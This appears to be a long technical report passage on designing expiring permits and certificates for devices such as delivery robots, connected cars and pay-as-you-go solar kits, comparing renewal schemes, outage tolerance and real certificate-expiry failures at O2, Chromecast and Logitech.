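In October 2021, older versions of widely used GPS time software were at risk of setting a computer's date back to March 2002. After such an error, an expiring device that checks only a permit's end date would accept every permit that has expired since 2002. A device that checks the start date too would reject today's permit as not yet valid and stop wrongfully. The check should therefore cover both dates, although this leaves the device stopped until it can get the right time.

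### Waking up with the wrong date

Getting the right time can be surprisingly hard. Suppose a delivery robot goes into storage in February 2026 and comes out in October. The clock's backup battery has died, so the clock starts from its factory setting, 1 January 2000. The robot then goes through these steps:

1. It finds no valid permit and opens a secure connection to the permit server.
2. The server sends its certificate, which is valid from 1 September to 30 November 2026.
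3. The robot compares those dates with its clock, finds that the certificate does not start for another 26 years, and closes the connection.
4. It tries a time server instead, but that server also identifies itself with a dated certificate, and the robot rejects it for the same reason.

The robot cannot accept a certificate until it knows the date, and it cannot learn the date until it accepts a certificate. It will keep retrying until someone intervenes, even though both servers and the network are working.

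One precaution is to save the latest trusted time in permanent memory and never let the clock start earlier than that. The robot's clock then starts in February 2026 instead of January 2000. This stops most old permits from working again, but this robot remains stuck because it still rejects the server's certificate, which isn't valid until September. Ignoring all dates at start-up would solve that problem, but the robot would then accept any expired certificate, including one whose private key someone has since stolen.

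A better answer is an authenticated time service with its own key. The factory stores the service's public key in the robot as a trust anchor, which the robot uses without checking any dates. When the robot wakes, it generates a nonce and sends it to the service. The service adds the current time, signs the two together and sends them back. The robot checks the signature and the nonce, sets its clock, and only then checks the permit server's certificate in the usual way.

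The robot can also calculate the largest possible error in the time it receives. If 4 seconds pass between sending the nonce and receiving the reply, the service read its clock at some point in those 4 seconds. The robot's new time is therefore at most 4 seconds slow, assuming the service's clock is right. If the reply takes an hour, the error could be almost an hour, so the robot should discard late replies and try again. This arrangement requires a signing key that never expires, which the manufacturer has to guard for as long as any robot depends on it. The robot should accept this key only for setting the clock.

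### Dated certificates and numbered permits

If the robot has a working clock, the simplest renewal is a new certificate with a later end date. The robot creates a new key pair and sends the public key to the certificate service, along with proof of its identity. The service checks that the operator still wants this robot to run, then signs a certificate for the new key with a start date and an end date. The robot checks the signature and both dates, saves the certificate, and uses it until it expires. If the reply gets lost, the robot asks again, and a second certificate for the same week gives it no extra time.

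Permits for an amount of use add up, so two permits for 100 hours each are worth 200 hours. The device therefore needs a record of the permits it has used, so that it doesn't count one twice. O'Gara and colleagues describe a scheme in which each permit includes a count of those that came before it, and the chip compares this with a monotonic counter. Robot 4172 might receive permit number 57, for 100 hours. It checks that the signature is valid, that the permit carries its serial number, and that the last permit it used was number 56. Then it adds the hours and moves the counter to 57. If someone presents number 57 again, the robot refuses it.

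The design also has to handle a power cut during a renewal. If the robot adds the hours first and loses power before it updates the counter, the same permit will work again. If it updates the counter first and loses power before it adds the hours, the customer loses 100 hours. The robot can avoid both outcomes by writing the new balance and counter value to a spare area of memory, then switching to that area in a single step.

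Numbered permits need no clock and no connection at the moment of use. An operator can put ten of them on a memory stick before a robot goes to a remote site. But the operator cannot easily take them back, so a robot that should have stopped can keep running until it uses up the permits issued in advance.

### A nonce and a signed reply

A device can prevent stockpiling without a calendar clock if it makes a new request for each renewal. The exchange is the one that sets the clock, except that the reply grants running time:

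1. The robot generates a nonce, stores it, and starts a timer.
2. It sends the nonce and its serial number to the permit server.
3. The server looks up the robot and decides whether to renew.
4. If so, it signs a message containing the nonce, the serial number and a period, such as 24 hours.
5. The robot checks the signature and compares the nonce with the stored one. If they match, it deletes the nonce and accepts the new period.

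The robot should measure the 24 hours from when it sent the nonce. Otherwise, someone could hold back a genuine reply for a week, then deliver it and gain a day of running that the server had not authorized for that time. If the robot sends its nonce at 8 a.m. and the reply arrives at 11 a.m., the permit should end at 8 a.m. the next day. The customer loses three hours of use, but the server can calculate when the robot will stop.

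A power cut during the exchange does little harm. The robot loses the nonce, ignores any reply to it, and starts again. The nonces must be unpredictable as well as new. If somebody could predict next month's nonce, they could request the reply now and save it. Small devices sometimes have little randomness available just after they start, so the designer has to provide a good hardware source of it.

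The disadvantage is that messages have to travel in both directions. The device itself doesn't need a network connection, because a technician could copy the nonce to a phone, drive to where there is reception, and return with the reply. For a fleet of 10,000 robots that renew daily, though, the server has to sign 10,000 separate replies every day and stay available to do it.

### Certificates loaded years ahead

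This problem is harder for cars, because many of them seldom connect to a server. Engineers have designed systems in which cars broadcast their speed and position up to ten times a second so that other cars can warn their drivers of a collision. Each car signs its messages, and the receivers check the signatures. If a car used the same certificate every day, anyone with a few roadside receivers could track its owner, so each car needs a large supply of short-lived certificates that do not identify it.

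*A Security Credential Management System for V2X Communications* (Brecht, Therriault and colleagues, 2018) describes the leading American design at the time. In an earlier field trial, each certificate was valid for 5 minutes, so a car needed 105,120 to cover a year, or more than 300,000 if it might go three years without a download. Storing that many would have cost too much, and more than 95% would have gone unused, since the average American commutes for less than an hour a day. In the newer design, each certificate is valid for a week, and the car has at least 20 at a time and can switch between them. At that minimum, a three-year supply is about 3,100 certificates. *A Survey of Security and Privacy Issues in V2X Communication Systems* (2022) reports weekly pools of between 10 and 100 in comparable schemes.

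The car does not have to create all those keys and upload them. The method uses elliptic curves, on which it is easy to multiply a public point *G* by a secret number *a*, but impractical to recover *a* from the result. The car sends one public key, *A* = *aG*, together with a function *f* that produces a series of random-looking numbers. A server can then calculate as many new public keys as it likes:

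*B*ᵢ = *A* + *f*(*i*)*G*

The matching private key is *a* + *f*(*i*). The server has *f* but not *a*, so only the car can calculate this key. A second server adds a random amount to each public key, so the first cannot identify the finished certificates and use them to track the car. The system keeps preparing weekly batches, which the car downloads whenever it has a connection.

A car with three years of certificates, however, can go on signing messages for three years after someone has tampered with it. The American system stops issuing certificates to such a car and revokes the ones it has through a list sent to other cars. Brecht and colleagues note that frequent renewal would make these lists unnecessary, but consider it unreasonable to assume that cars could connect often enough.

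### Unlocking them with a small code

*Activation codes* get around this by separating the delivery of certificates from permission to use them. The scheme that Verheul, Hicks and Garcia, in *IFAL*, propose gives a car a lifetime supply of certificates, probably at the factory. IFAL stands for "issue first, activate later". The authority divides the supply into periods called epochs and chooses a secret number for each one, which it keeps. The public key in certificate *i* of epoch *j* is

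*P*ᵢ = *K*(*k*ⱼ, *i*) × *P*

where *P* is the public key of a secure chip in the car, *k*ⱼ is the secret for that epoch, and *K* is a function that turns the secret and the certificate's number into a new number. To sign a message, the car needs the chip's own private key and also *K*(*k*ⱼ, *i*). It has the first from the start, but it cannot calculate the second until it receives *k*ⱼ.

Shortly before each epoch, the authority sends *k*ⱼ, encrypted, to a separate office that knows which car is which, and that office forwards it to the car. The secret is 128 bits long, and with a label the code fits into 28 letters and digits, short enough for a text message or for a mechanic to type in during a service. One code can unlock any number of certificates. Verheul and colleagues estimate that sending a single day's five-minute certificates directly would take 308 text messages. To remove a car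 from the system, the authority stops sending it codes, and the car can no longer sign once the current epoch ends.

IFAL sends each car its own code. In *uACPC*, from a related family of designs, the car holds encrypted batches of certificates and periodically decrypts them with activation codes. Designs in this family can use broadcasts by treating the vehicles as the ends of a branching tree. Every branching point has a secret, and a one-way function turns it into the secrets of the two branches below. If every vehicle may continue, the authority broadcasts the top secret in the tree, and each vehicle calculates its own code from it. To exclude one vehicle, the authority broadcasts the secrets of the branches that do not contain it. A tree with 14 levels is large enough for the invented fleet of 10,000 robots, so broadcasting 14 short secrets would renew 9,999 robots and exclude one. The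 broadcast can be public if each robot also needs its own private key to use the result.

Cars in these systems still need a roughly correct date. An IFAL car uses the time to select its certificate, and successive certificates overlap to allow for small differences between clocks. The design must prevent outsiders from setting the clock, because a car whose clock was set back would reuse an old certificate and become easier to track. But the owner gains little by changing the date, since the receiving cars check the certificate against their own clocks.

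A delivery robot that checks its own permit has no such outside check. A car without a valid certificate can also still drive, and other cars ignore its messages. To stop a robot, the code would have to unlock something the robot needs to work, such as an encrypted copy of its navigation model. The robot would also have to delete the unlocked copy when the period ended, so it would still need a protected countdown.

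### Codes typed on a keypad

Solar kits that use typed codes don't need a network connection, so they also avoid its cost. EnAccess' *Introduction to OpenPAYGO Tokens* puts the cost of a mobile modem at about $3 to $15, plus a subscription of 50 cents to $5 a month. A family that pays $0.40 a day pays about $12 a month, so the subscription alone could take 4% to 40% of that. A keypad is much cheaper, and EnAccess also recommends it as a backup for products with a modem.

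The customer has to type the code, so it must be short. A typical elliptic-curve signature is 512 bits, or about 155 decimal digits, which nobody would enter correctly. An OpenPAYGO code normally has 9. The method relies on a secret that the server and the kit share. EnAccess' *Customization of OpenPAYGO Tokens* and its companion page describe these steps:

1. The factory stores a secret key and a random starting code in the kit, and gives the server a copy of both.
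2. When the customer pays, the server moves to the next number in its count for that kit. From the key, the starting code, the count and the number of days, it calculates a 9-digit code.
3. The customer receives the code, usually by text message, and types it in.
4. The kit repeats the calculation for the next few counts. If one of the results matches, it reads off the number of days, changes its balance and records the count as used.

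A code can carry any value from 0 to 995 days. The value 998 ends the payment scheme, which is useful once the customer has paid in full. For products with only a few buttons, the server can convert the code into 15 digits, each from 1 to 4.

Some codes add days to the balance and others set it to a fixed number, and both kinds can go wrong. Suppose a customer buys 7 days and then 1 day, but enters the 1-day code first. A simple kit moves its count past the 7-day code and then rejects it, so the customer loses a week. EnAccess recommends accepting unused codes up to 10 places behind the latest one, so the kit has to record which of those have already been used.

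A code that sets the balance works regardless of the order, but its effect depends on when the customer enters it. Suppose a customer buys 10 days, and on day 5 buys 7 more. The server counts 5 days left and sends a code that sets the balance to 12. If the customer enters it immediately, the kit runs until day 17, as it should. If the customer waits until the kit switches off on day 10, it runs until day 22, and the seller has given away 5 days. EnAccess therefore prefers adding days in normal use and setting the balance only to correct a mistake. After a correction, the kit must refuse any older code for adding days, or the customer could use one to undo it.

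Because the code is short, the kit must slow down guessing. EnAccess suggests a wait of 1 minute after a wrong code, doubling each time up to 512 minutes. At that rate, 1,000 guesses take almost a year. The wait must survive a restart, but it should not be so long that a child playing with the keypad leaves the house dark for a week. Each kit should have its own key, because a solar kit holds the same secret that the server uses to create codes, unlike a device that stores only a public key. If a batch shares one key, extracting it from a single kit puts the others at risk.

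The server's count and the kit's can also fall out of sync, for instance after a server failure. EnAccess provides special codes to resynchronize them, but one type works at any time in the kit's life and would let a customer reuse old codes, so only technicians should have it. Any offline design needs a similar repair procedure, and anyone who can use it can, in effect, renew the device's permission.

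### Factory identity and working certificate

A server must identify a device before deciding whether to renew its permission. The certificate that proves the device's identity should not expire when the permission does. If a robot spends three years in storage and its only certificate expires after one, it can't prove its identity to request a new certificate. A technician would have to visit it or send it back to the factory.

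The usual solution is to give the device two kinds of certificate. According to Verheul and colleagues, the American and European systems for cars both give each vehicle a long-term certificate and a supply of short-term ones. The car receives the long-term certificate, which Brecht and colleagues compare to a passport, when it first joins the system. It shows this certificate to the authorities when requesting short-term ones, which it uses to sign its everyday messages. If a car misbehaves, the authorities put its long-term certificate on an internal list and refuse further requests. They do not need to broadcast anything about that certificate, because other cars never see it.

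A manufacturer of robots can do the same and set the factory certificate's end date so far ahead that no robot will reach it. This is less risky than it sounds, because the factory certificate only identifies the robot to the server, which can still refuse it permission to run. The robot also rarely uses the factory key and can keep it in a protected chip, whereas it uses the working key all day. A short life for the working certificate limits the damage if someone steals that key, and it gives the operator a regular occasion to decide whether the robot should continue.

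A factory identity can still fail early. An intermediate certificate above it may expire, as in the Chromecast case, so every link up to the trust anchor has to last as long as the identity does. The signature algorithm may also become insecure. Brecht and colleagues acknowledge that a large enough quantum computer would break the signatures in their system, and they designed it so that engineers could replace the algorithm. A robot meant to last 15 years needs a way to receive a new identity before its signatures can be broken.

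### Comparing the renewal methods

A robot can combine the methods, for example by normally using a nonce and a signed reply and accepting a typed code when the network is down, but it is then only as secure as the weaker method.

| Renewal method | Needs a clock? | Works offline? | Can someone stockpile renewals? | What must stay secret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dated certificate | Yes, with the correct date | Until the end date | Only if the issuer supplies certificates for future periods | The issuer's signing key and the device's private key |
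| Numbered permits for an amount of use | No, but it needs a counter that survives power loss | Yes, while the permits last | Yes, up to the number issued in advance | The issuer's signing key |
| Nonce and signed reply | A timer, but not the date | Between renewals; a person can also carry the messages | No, if the device allows one request at a time and limits its age | The server's signing key; nonces must be unpredictable |
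| Preloaded certificates with activation codes | Yes, with roughly the correct date | Between codes, which can arrive by text message, by broadcast or at a service | Certificates yes; codes only if the issuer releases them early | The issuer's signing key, the device's private key and all codes not yet released |
| Typed codes for solar kits | A steady clock, but not the date | Yes; the kit never needs a network | Yes, if the customer saves codes that add days | The key shared by the server and the kit |

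## Choosing the interval and surviving loss of connection

A delivery robot with a one-day permit and one renewal attempt a day stops if the mobile network is down when the attempt is due, whichever renewal method it uses. A simple formula shows how much longer the permit needs to be and the downside of the extra time.

### Outages against withdrawal

Let *T* be the validity period, *G* the grace period and *r* the renewal interval. The worst moment for a robot to lose its connection is just before a scheduled renewal, because it has already used up *r* since the last one. It can run for the rest of *T* + *G*, so the longest outage it is sure to survive is

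*D* = *T* + *G* − *r*

A withdrawal of permission takes longest to work if it comes just after a renewal. If no stop order reaches the robot, it keeps running for *T* + *G*, the permit length plus the grace period. This equals *D* + *r*, the longest outage the robot is sure to work through plus the renewal interval. Each extra day of tolerance for outages therefore adds a day to the time a stolen or faulty robot can keep working. With a 3-day permit, a 1-day grace period and daily renewal, a robot can always work through 3 days offline, but a withdrawal may not take effect for up to 4 days.

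The formula applies if the robot renews as soon as its connection returns. If it tries only every 6 hours, it can lose up to 6 hours of tolerance waiting for the next attempt.

### Short gaps and long ones

Suppose each of the 10,000 robots in the invented fleet loses its connection 20 times a year, for 6 hours on average. Each robot is then offline for about 1.4% of the year, so this network is less reliable than the one in the first example, where 99.9% of attempts succeeded. Suppose also that gap lengths follow an exponential distribution, in which short gaps are common and long ones quickly become rare. The chance that a gap lasts longer than *D* is then e^(−*D*/6 hours), which falls by a factor of about 55 with each extra day.

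The fleet has 200,000 gaps a year. If *D* is 1 day, 1.8% of them outlast it, causing at most about 3,660 wrongful stops a year. If *D* is 3 days, the maximum is about 1.2. Both are upper bounds because a gap slightly longer than *D* stops a robot only if it begins shortly before a renewal. If gaps begin at random times, the expected number of stops is about a quarter of the bound, or roughly 900 a year when *D* is 1 day.

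Three days looks like an excellent choice under the exponential distribution, which puts the chance of a gap longer than 14 days at less than one in a billion billion. In reality, a robot with a broken modem or a lapsed mobile subscription stays offline until somebody notices. If 1 gap in 1,000 lasts longer than 14 days, the fleet has 200 such gaps a year instead of practically none, and each one outlasts a three-day permission.

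| Outage a robot is sure to survive (*D*) | Longest delay in withdrawing permission (*T* + *G*) | Most wrongful stops a year, exponential gaps only | Most wrongful stops a year if 1 gap in 1,000 exceeds 14 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 day | 2 days | 3,660 | 3,860 |
| 2 days | 3 days | 67 | 267 |
| 3 days | 4 days | 1.2 | 201 |
| 7 days | 8 days | Almost 0 | 200 |
| 14 days | 15 days | Almost 0 | 200 |

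Raising *D* from 3 days to 14 prevents about one stop a year and makes withdrawal take almost four times as long. The other 200 or so robots still stop, at least if their gaps in connection typically last weeks or months. The company has to reach them some other way or accept the stops. Some stops will do no harm because the robot wasn't in use, for example if it had been forgotten in a locked storeroom.

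A small trial would probably miss the long gaps. A hundred robots running for a month would have about 167 gaps in total, with an 85% chance that none is a long one. To have a 95% chance of seeing at least one, the company needs about 3,000 gaps, or 150 robots running for a year. A month is also too short to show how long such a gap lasts. Until there is better data, it is safer to assume that some robots will lose connection for weeks than to extrapolate from the short gaps.

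The company can then compare the wrongful stops each extra day prevents with the extra use it gives thieves. Suppose thieves take 20 robots a year. Raising *D* from 2 days to 3 prevents up to 66 wrongful stops and gives the thieves up to 20 more robot-days of use. Raising it from 3 to 4 prevents about one more stop and gives them up to another 20 robot-days. If a wrongful stop and a stolen robot-day do about equal harm, 3 days is the best of the three choices.

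All this assumes that gaps occur independently on each device, but a citywide mobile network failure or an outage of the permit service cuts off many devices at once.

### Leases on computer files

*Leases* (Gray and Cheriton, 1989) describes a permission that expires unless it is extended. Workstations keep local copies of files from a central server, which saves time, but the copies go out of date when somebody changes the original. A *lease* lets a workstation rely on its copy for a fixed term, such as 10 seconds, during which the server must get the workstation's approval before changing the file. If the workstation has crashed or lost its connection, the server waits for the lease to run out and then makes the change, so an unreachable workstation can delay a change by no more than one term.

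The server can determine that the workstation's right has ended without receiving a message from it. Gray and Cheriton describe this as the ability to "draw conclusions after a passage of time, possibly in the absence of communication". An operator who withholds a robot's permit relies on the same reasoning. Once *T* + *G* has passed, the robot should have stopped, even if it is in a basement and has been out of contact for a week.

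The conclusion depends on the accuracy of the clocks. A workstation with a slow clock may keep using a lease after it has expired on the server. To prevent this, Gray and Cheriton shorten the lease at the workstation by the time the message takes to arrive, plus an allowance for the difference between the clocks. If a robot has a 4-day limit and its clock loses up to a minute a day, the operator should wait an extra 4 minutes before treating the robot as stopped.

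Longer leases need fewer messages. If *N* workstations each read a file *R* times a second, and the lease lasts *t* seconds at the workstation, the server handles

2*NR* / (1 + *Rt*)

renewal messages a second, counting requests and replies. The measured rate was 0.864 reads a second, so a 10-second lease cut these messages to about 10% of the number with no lease at all. Total traffic at the server was then only 4.5% higher than with a lease that never ended. Most of the saving came from the first few seconds, and longer leases added little. The measurements came from one workstation recompiling a program, so Gray and Cheriton had to estimate what would happen when several machines shared a file.

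A ten-second limit would be a poor choice for a robot, because a robot whose permit expires blocks the pavement. Gray and Cheriton assumed that failures were too rare to affect average response times, and a workstation whose lease expires normally loses only a moment getting another. The length of the outages should determine the robots' limit. Message traffic hardly matters for the fleet, since 10,000 robots renewing every hour make fewer than three requests a second.

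### Expiry in place of cancellation lists

An older way of keeping file copies up to date resembles revocation. In the later version of the Andrew file system, which Gray and Cheriton discuss, a workstation could keep a copy indefinitely, and the server promised to notify it of any change. If the notice didn't get through, the server made the change anyway, and the workstation might keep using an outdated file. To limit how long this could last, Andrew had workstations check with the server every ten minutes. Gray and Cheriton argued that a short lease would have avoided the inconsistency.

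A list of revoked certificates has the same weakness when it fails to arrive. The designer could have the robot refuse every certificate until a new list arrives, but the robot would then depend on regular deliveries to work, which is the main drawback of expiry.

Short-lived certificates are simpler than revocation lists because the authority just stops issuing them, and nobody has to distribute or search a list. This is one reason website certificates now have shorter lives. But every device must connect often and the authority must always be ready to sign, which is why the designers of the American system for cars kept their revocation lists.

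A fleet can use both stop orders and expiry. A server that follows Gray and Cheriton's scheme first asks each workstation for approval and waits for expiry only if one doesn't answer. Similarly, a robot operator can send a stop order and rely on expiry to stop any robots the order misses. With the exponential gaps, about 137 of the 10,000 robots are offline at any moment, and only two or three of those are still offline a day later. The rare long gaps add at least eight more. A working stop order reaches nearly the whole fleet within a day, which weakens the case for very short permits as a defence against a faulty model.

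Gray and Cheriton also describe a way to withdraw permission without contacting anyone. In their measurements, standard programs and other shared system files accounted for almost half of all reads, and nobody changed them. The server can broadcast one extension at regular intervals for a directory of such files. To change a file, it leaves that file out of the next broadcast and waits for the leases to end, so it doesn't need to know which workstations hold copies.

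An operator could withdraw a faulty navigation model in the same way, by leaving its version out of a daily broadcast permit. A permit broadcast to every robot can't stop just one stolen robot, though, so the operator would still need individual permits or a tree of activation codes.

### Shared cars outside mobile coverage

Losing connection can strand the user of a shared car. Paul (2020), writing in *The Guardian*, described a weekend trip in a car from Gig, a Californian car-sharing company with 65,000 users. After parking beside a remote stretch of coast for a short hike, Paul could not start the car with the phone app. There was no mobile coverage for about 40 miles around. It took five hours, two tow trucks and more than 20 phone calls to get the car going again.

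Gig told Paul that its cars re-sync with the company's systems every 24 hours for security. A car can't easily do this when it is out of mobile range, more than 50 miles outside its home zone, or moving. But a missed re-sync may not have disabled this car. Paul describes the cause only as "a software issue", and the company said its agents could not help remotely without a re-sync. The case is good evidence that a lost connection can block a repair, but weaker evidence that it caused the stop.

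The trouble continued after the first truck took the car to Paul's lodgings. The car could sync only over the mobile network, so the wifi there didn't help. Gig's staff at first refused another reset because the car had already had the maximum number for that day. For a designer, a gap is any period in which a device cannot complete a renewal, even if it has a signal. A car that can renew only when parked may travel through 100 miles of good coverage without being able to renew.

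Gig did have a local method, a card with a radio chip that could lock and unlock a car in areas of poor coverage. Customers had to order the card in advance and wait two weeks for it, and a fallback like that helps only those who expect to need it. Paul had used Gig more than 40 times without hearing of the card, and the company later promised to tell its members more about it.

Zipcar, a larger rival, stores more in the car. Lowrey's *When I Took My Zipcar Into the Wilderness* (2019) reports that its cars have internal memory and normally work without a connection. Out of coverage, they may fail if the driver has no physical card, or if the booking runs over or needs extending. The booking acts as a permit with an end time, and extending it requires a signal. This seems a sensible design, since the permit covers the whole planned trip and a renewal is needed only if the plan changes. Lowrey's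 own car had a flat battery, so the article describes the design but doesn't give an example of an expired booking. 404 Media's *A Total Meltdown* reports that Zipcar customers were also stranded when the company's app and website failed, so having a signal isn't always enough.

A car that needs a new instruction from a server each time it is used cannot tolerate any loss of connection. Digital Trends describes a Tesla owner who used the phone app in place of a key and got locked out about six miles from home because the phone could not load the app and the car could not receive instructions. Someone in the group had to run about two miles to find a signal.

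### Thirty days offline for a fighter jet

The F-35 fighter has a much longer allowance. Its logistics system, ALIS, helps crews plan missions, order parts and track the condition of each aircraft. According to Defense News (2016), a squadron's server can work for about 30 days without contacting its country's central server, and it uploads the stored data when the connection returns.

People disagreed about what would happen without the central servers. Users told the Government Accountability Office (GAO), the US Congress's audit agency, that the design had no backup and that one failure "could take the entire F-35 fleet offline" (*F-35 Sustainment*). The head of the F-35 programme denied that a lost connection could ground the fleet. General Ellen Pawlikowski, then in charge of the Air Force's equipment command, was closer to the programme's view, telling reporters that crews could fuel,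 fly and repair a jet without ALIS but would eventually have to report the parts they had used so that the supply chain could replace them.

The 30-day limit therefore applies to support for the aircraft and doesn't lock the aircraft itself. If the outage continued, crews would keep maintenance records by hand, as they do for older jets. Work would slow down and the central records would become less accurate, but nothing would stop on day 31. This suits equipment that people may need in an emergency, but it wouldn't help an operator disable a stolen aircraft.

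The time a device is allowed to run offline also needs to be tested in the field. The Marine Corps declared its first F-35s ready for operations in July 2015 without having tested whether ALIS, the aircraft's logistics system, could deploy to remote places. In 2018 GAO recommended that the programme operate the aircraft disconnected from ALIS for extended periods in a variety of scenarios, and the Defense Department agreed, according to GAO's *Weapon System Sustainment* (2020). The Pentagon has since begun to replace ALIS, but its test office, DOT&E, notes that the new system still depends on the same unit, country and enterprise levels.

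### Remedies and what they cost

The easiest remedy is usually to renew permission often, well before it expires. Shortening *r* increases *D* without lengthening *T* + *G*, so the robot can keep working through longer outages and withdrawing permission takes no longer. If *T* + *G* is 2 days and the gaps are exponentially distributed, switching from daily to hourly renewal raises *D* from 24 hours to 47 and cuts the expected number of wrongful stops from about 900 a year to about 73.

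In return, the server has to sign 240,000 permits a day instead of 10,000, and each robot uses more battery power and mobile data. Gray and Cheriton mention a similar drawback, since an idle workstation keeps extending leases that it isn't using. When a city's network comes back after an outage, thousands of robots may contact the server in the same second, so each should wait a random time before retrying. *D* can never exceed *T* + *G*, so if a robot already renews every hour, renewing every minute adds less than an hour to *D*.

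A second connection can reduce the gaps in coverage. The F-35 Joint Program Office describes a week-long test in which US airmen linked a deployed F-35 logistics server to the central one over satellite and mobile internet. For a delivery robot, a second mobile network or the depot's wifi would be more practical. Each connection adds hardware and perhaps a subscription, and neither helps a robot whose main computer has crashed. But accepting renewals over any available channel adds little security risk, because the robot checks the permit's signature whatever route it took. Paul's car could have used the wifi at the lodgings if Gig had designed it to.

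Stored spare permits help a robot that is about to go somewhere without coverage. The operator might load seven extra permits, one for each day of the trip. The robot can then tolerate a longer loss of connection, with the same trade-off as a longer permit, because seven spare days add 7 to both *D* and *T* + *G*. Unlike longer permits for every robot, spares go only to the robots that need them. The operator can also make the later permits more restrictive, for example by limiting the last three days to a lower speed. When the robot reconnects, it should discard any spares that the operator has cancelled.

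Local renewal, in which somebody brings a permit to the robot by phone, cable or memory stick, is the best way to handle rare, long gaps in connection. It doesn't change *T* + *G*, so it doesn't slow withdrawal. Gomes suggests something similar for AI hardware at isolated sites, where a chip could check its licence offline and receive a new one by physical delivery. The cost is mostly labour and depends heavily on when the technician sets out.

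If the fleet renews daily and *D* is 3 days, a robot has 3 days left when it first misses a renewal, because it has used *r* of its *T* + *G*. If the company sends a technician after one more day without contact, it will make up to 3,860 trips a year, mostly to robots that would have reconnected on their own. If it waits two days, it will make at most about 270 trips, nearly three-quarters of them to robots with a real problem. The technician then has only one day to reach the robot, which is feasible in a city but not on a remote farm. A company with distant robots must either use a larger *D* or accept more wasted trips.

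The technician also has to find the robot. Its last reported position may be out of date, and if the robot is behind a locked door, the technician may have to call the building's owner first.

### Using the grace period

In the formula, a day of grace counts the same as a day of validity. If a device does the same things in both periods and warns nobody, the grace period only lengthens the permit. It becomes useful when the device does less during it, or when somebody uses the warning to arrange a renewal.

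Allowing reduced function lets the designer set separate limits for full function and for any function at all. Suppose a delivery robot has a 2-day permit followed by 2 days of grace, during which it finishes its deliveries at walking pace and accepts no new ones. With daily renewal, it keeps full function through any outage of up to 1 day and keeps moving through any outage of up to 3 days. In a fleet with rare long gaps, up to 3,860 outages a year would slow a robot down, but no more than about 201 would stop one. Hourly renewal would cut slowdowns to about 280. If the operator withdraws permission, full function will end within 2 days and all function within 4.

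Gomes proposes a similar sequence for AI hardware, in which a missed check-in restricts a chip's functions without shutting it down at once. As with the other responses to expiry, the value of this approach depends on why the operator withheld the permit. Letting the robot run at walking pace for two more days does little harm if a customer has paid late, but it prolongs the danger if the robot fails to see pedestrians.

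The warning has to reach somebody who can act in time. A 2-day grace period that begins on a Friday evening may run out before the maintenance office opens on Monday. The company could add a day of grace, pay for weekend cover, or issue permits that expire only on weekday mornings. With weekday-morning expiry, a permit due to end on Friday evening would have to last until Monday morning, which gives a thief more than two extra days, or end on Friday morning, which cuts the time the robot can run without a connection by half a day.

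A restart must not extend the grace period, just as it must not extend the permit. Otherwise, anyone could keep a robot running at walking pace by removing its battery every other day.

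## How deployed certificates and keys have failed

Delivery robots that can work for three days without a connection may keep working after a certificate that every renewal depends on expires, if someone finds the cause and gets a repair to them in time. The best evidence on how long that takes comes from ordinary products that stopped working by accident.

### An expiry inside a phone network

At 4:30 a.m. on 6 December 2018, the British mobile operator O2 lost its data services. O2 had 25 million direct customers, and the failure also affected smaller phone companies that use its network. O2 used software from the Swedish supplier Ericsson to manage phones' connections as they moved around the network. According to *O2 network outage* (2019), the decision on the case by the communications regulator Ofcom, the outage happened because a certificate in this software expired, which made the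 software fail.

The certificate was hardcoded, meaning the developers had written it into the program itself. An operator normally can't inspect or replace such a certificate without a new version of the program.

O2's incident team started work within 20 minutes but took about 12 hours to find a fix that worked. O2 then restored services in stages to avoid overloading the network, which took nearly half of the outage. The 2G and 3G services returned by 9:30 p.m., and the last of the 4G service returned at 3:12 a.m. the next day, 22 hours and 42 minutes after the expiry.

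O2 tested the software it bought, and Ofcom considered its procedures robust. But O2 had not designed the tests to find this kind of error, and nobody had told the company that the software contained the certificate. An acceptance test shows how software behaves on the day of the test, when a certificate with a year left still works.

Ofcom concluded that O2 had taken all appropriate steps and could not feasibly have done more beforehand. That finding concerns O2's legal duties and does not settle whether Ericsson, which supplied the software, could have prevented the failure. Ofcom now expects operators to ask suppliers how they manage certificates, and it reminded operators that outsourcing part of a network does not excuse them from their obligations. A robot company that buys a navigation module is in a similar position, because its robots may depend on expiry dates that only the supplier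 knows.

The fault also affected networks outside Britain. On the afternoon of the outage, Ericsson's *Update on software issue impacting certain customers* (2018) reported disturbances in several countries, all at customers running one of two versions of the software. Ericsson's initial analysis identified an expired certificate as the main issue, and Ofcom reached the same conclusion in its decision 11 months later. Most of the affected networks recovered the same day, so O2 was among the slower to recover.

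Neither account explains what the software used the certificate for, which matters in judging the design. If the certificate protected only a maintenance link, for example, the software could have dropped that link and kept carrying customers' data. The developers may never have decided what the software should do at expiry, because they did not expect the certificate to expire in use.

### A ten-year certificate in a streaming device

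Google's Chromecast is a small device that plays internet video on a television. On 9 March 2025, second-generation Chromecasts and a related audio model began to show an error. *Chromecast chaos* (Cluley, 2025) reports that the problem appeared to come from an intermediate certificate that had expired that day, ten years after it was issued. Google's servers could no longer confirm that the devices were genuine, although the devices themselves still worked.

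Ten years is less generous than it seems for a cheap gadget, because the period starts when the authority issues the certificate. A device made four years later has only six years left, and a customer who buys it from old stock has less. Owners also kept these devices longer than Google may have expected. In Lon.TV's *2nd Generation Chromecast DRM Certs Expired*, a video reviewer whose own unit failed expresses surprise at how many people were still using them.

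The error message made things worse. Owners read that their device was untrusted, possibly because its firmware (built-in software) was outdated. Many people respond to a message like that with a factory reset, but Google warned owners not to try one because they might be unable to set the device up again.

The reset was harmful because it probably erased the home network's details, and the set-up procedure included the check that was now failing. A reset Chromecast therefore couldn't get online to receive a repair. Google's repair supports this explanation. According to Lon.TV, Google sent new firmware over the internet to devices that still had their settings, while owners who had reset theirs had to wait for a new version of Google Home, the phone app that sets up the device.

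Google was still working on a repair when Cluley wrote on 13 March, four days after the expiry. It released the firmware update first and then the app update, which it expected to take several more days to reach everyone. Owners whose devices had kept their settings only had to wait, because the expired certificate had blocked casting but the devices could still receive updates.

### An updater that needed the same certificate

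In January 2026, a certificate expired inside Options+ and G Hub, Logitech's two main Mac programs for customising its devices, such as mice. According to Maruccia, in *Logitech's Mac apps broke because their own security certificate expired*, the programs would no longer start, and the devices went back to their default settings.

This check ran on the user's own computer and involved no outside server. The certificate secured messages between parts of the software, and Joe Santucci, Logitech's head of global marketing, explained on Reddit that the settings were also stored on the computer. A device that never needs a network can therefore still expire by accident if its components identify themselves to one another with certificates that have expiry dates. A robot whose camera, motor controller and main computer authenticate each other this way has the same weakness.

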